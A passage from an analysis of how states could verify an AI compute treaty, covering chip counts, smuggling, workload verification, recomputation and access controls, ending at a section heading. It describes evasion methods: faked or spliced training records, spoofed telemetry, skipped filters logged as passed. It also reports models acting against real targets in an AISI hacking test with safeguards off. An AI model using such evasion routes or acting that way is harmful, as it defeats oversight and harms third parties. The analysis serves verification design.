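Public surveys also miss a great deal. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. A year earlier, the first version covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. This is quick progress for a group that works mostly from commercial images, permits and news reports. Much of the rest is in smaller or less publicised sites that Epoch AI hasn't covered yet, so it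 isn't necessarily hidden. An intelligence agency with its own satellites has probably seen more.

Three of the gaps matter for a treaty. Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts may add up to significant capacity. Standard Amazon buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Coverage is also weaker outside the United States, where fewer permits are public. The Federal Reserve's (2026) analysis of AI computing treated the figures for China as lower bounds because coverage was limited and Chinese data were opaque. An American verifier would therefore have the least public evidence about China, the country it most wanted to check, while a Chinese verifier could use public planning documents from states such as Ohio.

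Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by computing capacity, draws 946 megawatts for 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 29,000 chips in the example need about 25 megawatts. This is above the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable, but well below the size below which Epoch AI says its own coverage becomes sparse. An analyst who knew where to look would probably recognise such a building. Finding it among the other industrial buildings in a large country is harder, and a state trying to hide it could put it underground or, as Baker and colleagues mention, under water.

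Analysts can use other records to decide where to look. Power companies know who uses a lot of electricity. Data centers also need transformers, cooling units and other specialised equipment besides chips, and Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers' documents could show where the equipment went. Wasil and colleagues suggest having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag possible money laundering. These methods need the cooperation of companies and banks, often in third countries, and shell companies can hinder all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats images as one tool among several.

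Staff may be the best source, because they know what they are working on and a large secret project needs a lot of them. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016, and they later shared $83 million in awards. An engineer who informed on a project in an authoritarian state would take a much greater risk, and the government might prevent any contact with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person, so that talking to an inspector is not suspicious in itself.

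AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside lab and data center employees could make an unapproved training run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air traffic control. That seems plausible for a lab that inspectors already visit, but it doesn't help with a site they don't know about.

### How many chips have gone missing

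Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well supply-chain tracing works against people with strong reasons to evade it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. If gathered in one place, those chips could complete the example run in less than five days.

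The estimate combines two approaches. In the first, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles. The first approach gave a median of 530,000 and the second a median of 700,000. Both depend on guesses about unobserved smuggling. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling, and based its central value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

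Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at around 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk's estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

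Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. We would expect such a gap if smugglers deceived Malaysian customs but had no reason to deceive Chinese customs. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much less by tracing individual shipments. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total.

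Nvidia's check of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembled a treaty inspection. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. The missing 50,000 would be more than enough for the example run. Nobody has shown publicly where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China. A treaty body would also have to find out where missing chips went, and would need rules on how long the owner had to account for them.

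Smuggling is an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. American export controls rely heavily on companies' compliance programs (Fortune, 2026), and no inspector checks the chips when they reach China, where selling them is legal. Under an agreement, China would have to declare its chips however it had obtained them, and a smuggled chip in a declared data center would not threaten the cap. Still, the estimates suggest that a 3% error is not an especially pessimistic assumption for a system that relies on records and has few inspectors.

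### Growing stocks and cheaper training

If inspectors miss the same percentage of chips each year, the missed chips could support a larger training run as the stock grows. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a national stock grows at that rate from one million H100-equivalents, inspectors who always miss 3% will miss 75,000 after one year and nearly half a million after three. Newer chips also provide the same capacity in smaller numbers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal in capacity to 2 million H100s, and fewer than 12,000 of them would be enough for the example run.

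Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computing a given capability needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this need falls to a third each year. The table combines that estimate with a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year to show how small an error could hide a 100-day run.

| Years from now | National stock (H100-equivalents) | Error that hides a run of 10^26 operations | Error that hides a run producing today's 10^26 capability |
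|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 2.5 million | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 15.6 million | 0.2% | 0.007% |

After three years, inspectors would have to account for all but about 1,100 chips' worth of capacity out of 15.6 million. No method described here is nearly that accurate across a whole country.

Whether the number of missing chips grows depends on where they come from. If they are left over from before the agreement, their number is fixed. Thirty thousand missing chips would be 3% of the stock at the start but 0.2% three years later, because all the new chips would come from monitored factories. If chips continue to disappear from the supply chain, the hidden stock grows along with the legal one. The smuggling figures look more like this second case. Epoch AI's estimate for China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000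 in 2025, while new capacity worldwide grew 2.7 times. Tighter export rules explain part of the rise, so fewer chips might disappear under an agreement that removed the reason for smuggling.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, but each reduction would bring in more owners, including universities and small companies, and make the count harder. Scher and Thiergart worked on their report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* of it says that states will eventually have to change which hardware counts as AI computing at all. Governments could also restrict research on more efficient training, but a new algorithm can exist on a whiteboard, where counting chips would never find it. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification and do not claim to have solved it.

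Even a perfect chip count cannot show how the chips are used. Colossus 2 could complete the example run in under three days, and an inspector who came once a month would find every chip in its place before and after. Large declared sites therefore also need some check on what their chips are computing.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results and need very fast connections, but researchers are getting better at training over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Six groups of that size would be enough for the example. Each would draw only about 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

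The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted had a gap of this kind. Under its sixteen-H100 limit on unregistered clusters, chips counted together if the connections between them were faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they worked on a task together. An evader could still break the rule by placing many small groups of chips in different buildings and connecting them over the ordinary internet. An inspector who found one group would see only what looked like a small, legal set of chips, and the owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

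MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes closing the gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. Without that rule, an evader could use older chips that have more memory relative to their computing power. About fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for instance, have the computing power of sixteen H100s but roughly three times the memory. In the paper's simulation of training over slow connections, the rule nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many locations.

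MIRI thinks such a network would very likely be discovered. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of locations, and some of them would probably talk. Inspectors who found one location might trace its internet traffic to others. The agreement would also begin by locating nearly all existing chips, which would leave few for an evader to use. This last point holds only if the initial count succeeds. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried.

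The argument is strongest for runs at the frontier, but the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft begins at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the example. If slow connections didn't reduce efficiency, eighteen groups of sixteen H100s could reach that in 100 days, with chips worth about $9 million at 2025 prices. Slow connections would reduce it, so the number of groups needed might be several times higher. Even so, a few dozen locations need only a handful of trusted technicians, and the chance that one of them would talk is much smaller than in a network of tens of thousands.

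## Checking what known data centers are running

Workload verification means finding out what a known set of chips has been computing, preferably without exposing the owner's models or its customers' conversations. Inspectors need it because counting every chip in a data center doesn't show what the chips compute.

### Telling training from inference

The simplest check identifies only the type of work a data center is doing. In pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, thousands of chips work in sync and exchange results constantly. Inference usually runs on small groups of chips that handle separate requests, so little data passes between groups, and the load rises and falls with demand. These differences affect how the chips use power, memory and network connections, and software can be trained to recognise them.

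Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already produce and does not inspect the model or the data. They ran five rounds in which an evader tried to disguise training and the monitor adapted, using 20 families of disguise and nine types of chip. The classifier sorted workloads into two classes with 98.2% accuracy. That is impressive for a method with so little overhead, but if it misclassified legitimate jobs at the same 1.8% error rate, a site with 10,000 of them would trigger 180 false alarms.

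The readings also come from the machine being checked. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal from the developer of one such classifier, warns that an operator could exploit flaws in Nvidia's software or the operating system to insert false readings that make training look like inference. The project is therefore switching to separate hardware sensors.

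Better sensors won't help much in detecting reinforcement learning, a later phase of training. The model attempts a large number of problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Much of the work is producing the attempts, which is inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for AI companies to publish how they use their chips, counts these attempts as internal inference. A site whose chips spend 90% of their time on inference could therefore be serving customers or training its owner's next model, and power readings don't show where the outputs go. Even a customer's conversation can become training data later, so Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether each piece of inference feeds back into training.

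Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a physical restriction instead. The owner would divide its chips into groups of limited size, and devices would slow the traffic in and out of each group to a rate high enough for inference but too low for frontier training. The company, which is developing verification systems, wants to make it uneconomic to train a model ten or more times larger than today's frontier models. The limit would probably slow reinforcement learning less than pre-training, because a group of chips that generates attempts mostly has to send out text and occasionally receive new weights.

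Baker and colleagues consider this sort of classification a useful supplement but too coarse to verify rules on particular kinds of training or deployment. To verify those rules, the Verifier has to know which model, data and code the chips ran.

### Recomputing a random sample

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what known data centers are running. Chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they held. Developers would keep records of how each training run produced its weights, and inspectors would test those records by repeating parts of the run. Much of the later work builds on this proposal.

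Repeating part of a training run is fairly simple in principle. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. The Verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the first, trains it on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the second. If a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the original computation.

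Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a complete system of this kind in detail. For a provider that answers customers' requests, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters or leaves a group of chips. They turn each stretch of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change and doesn't reveal what the data were.
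2. The hashes go to both the Verifier and the Prover. The Prover keeps the data themselves, along with a list of what each stretch contains.
3. Some time later, the Verifier picks hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The Prover feeds those data into an isolated set of computers on its own site. These check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model on the declared input to see whether it produces the recorded output.
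5. Software checks the work against the agreed rules, for example that the model is on an approved list. The Verifier learns only that the sample passed, or which hashes to investigate.

The Prover has to commit to its records before the Verifier picks the sample. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for the sample and invent the rest. If the Prover cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check. If the recomputed output differs from the recorded one, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so somebody has to investigate.

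The two sides also have to trust the isolated computers. Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever agree on a chip they both trust. According to the draft, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics acceptable to both sides and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya would therefore use three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same inputs, and a result leaves only if all three produce it. Each side watches the outgoing signal through a fiber splitter, which is easy to inspect because it is little more than two strands of fused glass. Harack and colleagues instead propose putting simple verification hardware in every data center and doing the confidential analysis in one separate data center that both sides check.

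### Fake records and undeclared work

A successful recomputation shows that the declared work would produce the declared result, but not that the Prover did that work. As Baker and colleagues explain, a developer could submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. The recomputation would match even though the weights came from another run, perhaps one on forbidden data. A developer could also splice together the records of two runs. Only the interval at the join would fail recomputation, and a random sample of intervals would probably miss it.

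The Verifier has several partial defences. It can insist on random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which makes it much harder to prepare a fake in advance. It can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it supposedly just learned from. Tests like this take little compute, so the Verifier can run them on every interval and leave no splice untested. However, the data order cannot be fixed in advance in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data as it learns. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how those data were generated, but they say that experiments on all these defences have been limited and that someone may find new attacks.

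Even if every record is genuine, the chips may have done other work that nobody declared. The Verifier can look for undeclared work by comparing what the chips could have done with what is on record, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a site runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10^24 operations. If the code used 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run took about 694,000 chip-hours, which is nearly all of the site's time. If it used 50%, the run took only 556,000, and almost a quarter of the time is unexplained. The Verifier therefore has to know what share of peak speed the declared code could reach, which varies from below 1% to around 90% depending on the task and the hardware.

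Power meters can narrow the range, but power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, the cooling and the weather. Meta noticed that its throughput while training Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Such errors matter most at large sites. If inspectors could not account for a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity, that fifth could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

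Cankaya also describes ruling out hidden work by leaving no memory free for it. The verifier fills a group of chips with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of it back under a tight deadline. A machine that has used some of its memory for a secret model can't return them in time. Filling the fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling the storage drives would take hours, so the verifier could do this only occasionally.

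### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Recomputation needs evidence, which can come from the chips, from devices attached to them, or from people. Baker and colleagues organise the options into six layers. In principle, each layer could be enough for verification by itself, including the search for hidden chips.

| Layer | How it would expose a breach | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
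| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code, model and data they used | Features secure against states, on all relevant chips | Attackers have broken similar features |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips doesn't fit the declared work | Taps vetted by both sides and software to interpret the traffic | The most revealing taps require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use or other readings don't fit the declared work | Sensors, trusted computers for recomputation, good models of each workload | Wide margins of error |
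| Whistleblower programs | Staff report it | Private contact with inspectors, protection, rewards | A small and loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the declaration | A right to question staff on agreed subjects | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal it | A capable intelligence service, but not the Prover's consent | Other states can't easily check the findings |

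Security features in the chips offer the clearest view, because every other method has to infer from outside what the chips did. But these features are hard to secure. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

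The verification layers that depend on people could start soonest. AI developers listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants. Projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. That is true of chip signatures and whistleblowing, but some layers share weaknesses. A handful of loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. Taps and sensors both depend on trusted computers and on software that can tell a real workload from a fake. The six layers therefore probably provide less assurance than six independent checks would, although they protect each other to some extent. For example, tampering with the sensors requires technicians, who could report it.

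*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the verification equipment into the packaging around each chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the chip and a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in or out of the chip. The simpler processors on many chips could combine their records and certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that signs these certificates and could also destroy the chip.

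The second processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a large training run that lacked a license, or encrypt a model's weights so they worked only on approved devices with the required safeguards. This would make breaches harder to commit as well as easier to detect, but whoever controlled the rules could switch off another country's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold that control. They are confident that some version is technically feasible and expect early versions to compromise on security.

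### Which model ran, and whether the filter was on

The same equipment can check large-scale inference, which is in some respects easier to check than training. A training run may use a whole data center and pass enormous amounts of data between its chips. For inference, Cankaya would put a tap around each group of a few hundred chips. Most of the heavy traffic stays inside the group, so the taps record mainly the requests and replies.

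If a treaty allows only approved models, a provider might secretly replace one with an unapproved model while its records still name the approved one. When the Verifier runs the approved model on a sampled request, the reply will almost certainly differ from the recorded one, because two models rarely produce the same several hundred words. A slightly altered copy is harder to catch, since its short replies may match. Cankaya suggests also recording a compressed version of the model's internal calculations, which would differ even when the replies matched.

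The Verifier could check a required filter by running it again, along with the model. The record of each exchange would include the request, the filter's verdict and the reply. A provider could try to save money by skipping the filter and writing "passed" on every record. Those records would match the recomputed verdicts except on requests that the filter should have stopped. If these were one in a thousand, a provider with a billion requests would have a million wrong records, and a 0.1% sample would include about a thousand of them. Recording the filter's numerical score instead of a simple pass would expose the deception sooner.

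Dean and Larsen's logging scheme adds a second check on filters. Each entry for a monitoring program would point to the work it had monitored, so a request without a matching entry would be easy to spot. In their example of a company's accounts, safeguard classifiers take 4% of all computing. A company that falsely claimed to run them would have to explain how it had used that 4%.

This is consistent with Harack and colleagues' view that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. Recomputation establishes what the provider's machines did, but whether a use was misuse also depends on who asked and why.

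### What a sample can and cannot catch

If the Verifier checks a fraction *f* of all records and *n* of them are false, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table gives that chance for several cases, assuming that recomputation always exposes a false record and never flags a true one.

| False records | 0.1% of records checked | 1% checked | 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
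| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a provider falsifies 3,000 records and the Verifier checks 0.1% of all its records, the Verifier has a 95% chance of discovering this, however many records the provider has. To have the same chance of finding a single false record, the Verifier would have to check 95% of all records, which would take nearly as much computing as the original service.

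Three thousand false records could hide very little computing. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations for a reply of 1,000 tokens, so one H100 at half its peak speed could produce 3,000 replies in about 14 minutes. A Prover that disguised a training run of 10^26 operations as ordinary replies of this length would need about 700 billion false records. The Verifier could check one record in a hundred billion and expect to draw about seven of the false ones. Inference generally uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the number of false records might be ten times lower, but checking one record in ten billion would make up for that.

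Sampling is therefore extremely effective at detecting large violations. It is almost useless for detecting a violation that consists of one conversation, and giving the Verifier more computing power barely changes this. Cankaya argues that a state will be deterred from cheating if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds its expected gain. A 95% chance of detection would deter most governments, but a 0.1% chance probably wouldn't deter anyone who expected to gain much.

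Honest mistakes would also make violations harder to detect than the table indicates. Suppose a provider has a billion records and the Verifier recomputes a million of them. If technical faults make one honest record in 10,000 fail, the Verifier will find about 100 mismatches in a typical sample. Three thousand false records would add only about three more, too few to notice. The 95% figure therefore holds only if honest recomputation almost never fails, or if investigators can trace each failure to its cause. Cankaya recommends that states test the system beforehand to learn its usual faults. Otherwise, a Prover that knew the normal error rate could blame its violations on technical faults.

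Sampling therefore does little to detect the small-scale use that Baker and colleagues leave out of their analysis. They think two of their six layers, security features in chips and network taps, might still detect it. Both can in principle record everything a chip does, so a Verifier might confirm that it knew of every use of a model and that the model's weights never left a set of monitored chips. Sensors are too imprecise for this, and whistleblowers and interviews are unlikely to help, since a small deployment needs very few people. The two promising layers also require the most new engineering, and they work only while the weights stay on the monitored chips.

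### What engineers had built by late 2026

Most of the parts exist in some form, but nobody has assembled them into a system that could withstand a hostile state. The most familiar part is the network tap. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telecommunications companies use taps for lawful surveillance. Cankaya lists what is missing for AI, including a hard-wired device to remove hidden signals from traffic, a secure way to raise an alarm, and reliable data on what passes through an AI data center's cables. Engineers at Amodo Design are testing whether passive taps can keep up with the fastest connections. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

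Recomputation is more developed. Its main technical obstacle is that chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can eventually change a word in a reply. The Verde system avoids this by fixing the order of operations and using more precise arithmetic, and it has produced identical outputs on different Nvidia chips. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that also deals with this problem at a workshop in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

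According to the workshop report, current methods can feasibly prove which version of a model is running. Such proof is also commercially useful, because customers want to know they are getting the model they pay for and developers want to detect tampering. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to a particular set of weights. A comment on Cankaya's LessWrong draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That order makes sense technically, although audits come too late to stop a forbidden training run.

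Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which encrypts data while it is being processed and certifies what software is running. Baker and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions aren't practical for the largest models.

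#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. Ideally, a developer could prove that it had kept to a training cap without showing anyone its model, and the Verifier wouldn't need to trust any of the developer's hardware. The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review earlier proof systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One took about an hour to prove a single result from an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. A faster one took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Another took about 250 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning on a model of that size, whereas a frontier training run has millions of steps on a much larger model.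 An earlier estimate, which they attribute to Baker and colleagues, was that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, a cluster would need more than 1,300 years to prove one day of its own work.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the developer's verification cost to between 2% and 10% of the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. The developer publishes hashes of its data, starting weights and many intermediate results as training proceeds, while taps record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks random steps, and the developer has to prove that those steps, rather than the whole run, were correct. This is the same commit-and-sample approach, with a proof in place of the trusted facility.

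The figure is an estimate for a system that doesn't yet exist. Most of it is the overhead of making chips round numbers in a repeatable way, which was 1.6% to 8.2% in a test with eight H100s and a model of 7 billion parameters. Some common ways of dividing a large model among chips would add much more overhead until someone writes better software. The authors expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months. It would cover pre-training of models that use all their parameters for every token, but not mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only some of them. It also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centers. A developer could therefore prove that its pre-training was within the limit and then do a great deal more training without proving anything about it.

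Proofs for inference may arrive sooner. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years and that real-time proofs for frontier models in the coming years are increasingly plausible.

### What still rests on self-reporting

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification to be possible by then even if developers could train models across many small sites and governments used AI for secret work. For agreements on AI-enabled weapons, they expected the outlook for verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period.

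Five years of serious effort would require far more money than the field was receiving when Baker and colleagues wrote. They identified $4.1 million in grants for hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025. Together, these sums are a small fraction of the cost of one frontier training run. The May 2026 workshop attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, so interest has grown, but the five-year effort probably has not begun.

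If states signed an agreement now, inspectors could count chips at declared sites, interview staff, set up whistleblower programs and use power readings to look for obvious training runs. Providers could probably show which model was answering requests, at least to someone who trusted their hardware supplier. States would have to rely on developers' word for the rest. The European Union's AI Act applies special rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 operations, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that even this threshold relies on the developer's own report.

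Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 is meant to make such reports more useful. Each AI company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, with the user, model and data for each piece of work. It would use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, research on capabilities takes 64% of a company's computing, serving customers 19%, and idle chips 7%. Companies that agreed to slow down could do less capabilities research and use the freed chips to serve more customers.

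This avoids having to tell training from inference, because reinforcement learning counts as capabilities work whichever type of computing it uses. But somebody has to decide what each project is for, and a company could describe an experiment as safety research when it also improved the model. A company could also do the work on chips outside the scheme. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, randomly chosen from those the companies classed as harmless, and that companies eventually be legally liable for false reports.

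They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They say additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. If this means 6% of a company's computing, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport the work of 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

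## Checking access controls and misuse prevention

Even a perfect record of a company's computing would not show whether its customers had permission to use its models, or what they did with the answers. A treaty could cover these matters with two duties. Access control limits who may use a model or hold a copy of it, and misuse prevention limits what permitted users can do with it. Serving a banned customer breaks the access rule even if the request is harmless, and a provider that vets its customers carefully may still fail to stop one of them from planning a cyberattack with its model.

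### Deciding who gets in

Access control starts with identity checks. For an ordinary chatbot account, an email address and a payment card may be enough. A company that wants access to a more dangerous model might have to prove that it exists, name the employees who will use the model and explain what the model will be used for.

Stricter checks let a provider sort customers into tiers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5 is on general sale, with extra classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless) to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer classifiers and is open only to organisations that Anthropic invites through Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. These details come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of a company document.

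Providers also refuse service to whole countries. They can use an internet address, a phone number or the bank that issued a card to estimate a customer's location. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that Russian operators had evaded this restriction by disguising their location. OpenAI banned their accounts in October 2026. Regional limits probably stop many casual users, but they are a weak barrier to a state.

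Nationality is harder to check than location because an internet address doesn't show a user's citizenship. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not US citizens, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A treaty that limited access by nationality would presumably require something like a passport check for every user.

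### What inspectors can examine

Inspectors would probably begin with the provider's written rules, which are the easiest evidence to obtain. CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks for frontier models, all of which call for developers to assess risks, mitigate them and publish a safety framework, often in redacted form. The frameworks differ much more on outside review. California's law only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor, while a recently approved Illinois law makes outside evaluation compulsory.

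Inspectors could then draw a random sample of customer accounts and ask for the documents behind each one. If 5% of the accounts in a restricted tier had no proper identity documents, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. A complete file is weaker evidence, because the customer may be a front. The Russian operators used a fabricated identity to run a supposed research center in Latin America, and OpenAI believes the local staff did not know who they were working for. If a center like that applied for trusted access, its employees could mislead an inspector while answering honestly.

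Logs of who used a model and when can reveal problems that account files can't. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a digital access key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. ai.rud.is reports that Mythos Preview was accessible for about two weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because the key was genuine, the account files could have been in order throughout. An inspector who compared the key's use with the list of permitted users might have noticed the unauthorised access.

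Inspectors can also submit test applications, including some that should fail under the rules. This provides the most direct evidence that identity checks work, but the provider's management must agree to it and the staff who process applications must not know about it. A foreign government that tried this without agreement would itself be committing fraud. Test applications also don't detect customers who passed the checks honestly and later shared their access.

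Access control covers copies of a model as well as accounts, so inspectors would also have to examine how the provider protects the weights. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not claim that they can stop the most sophisticated insiders or state attackers, and it believes that no frontier developer can currently do so. Inspectors could confirm measures such as two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data. However, if a capable state had already stolen a copy, the provider might have no record of it.

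### Filters, account monitoring and bans

Misuse prevention usually has several layers. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. An input filter checks each request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the reply before the customer receives it. The output filter matters because a harmless-looking question can produce a dangerous answer.

Providers monitor accounts to find patterns across many requests. Someone planning an attack may ask dozens of questions that would each be unremarkable from a student or a network engineer. For this reason, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. It reports that only by looking across many requests did it catch several attacks on customers that were carried out through the customers' own compromised accounts or keys. Some customers now pay for a service that keeps no data, so they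 will lose privacy they were promised if monitoring improves.

When a provider detects misuse through monitoring, it can close the account. Closing it has little effect if the same person can open another, so preventing misuse depends partly on identity checks.

An outsider can test the filters by sending prohibited requests and recording the replies. Inspectors could test monitoring by setting up accounts that imitate a misuse campaign and measuring how long the provider takes to notice. They could also sample past alerts and check what staff did about each one. Such tests need care because they can cause harm themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards off and internet access on. The models took action against real targets in ten of those runs, according to ai.rud.is.

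### A filter that was off for eleven months

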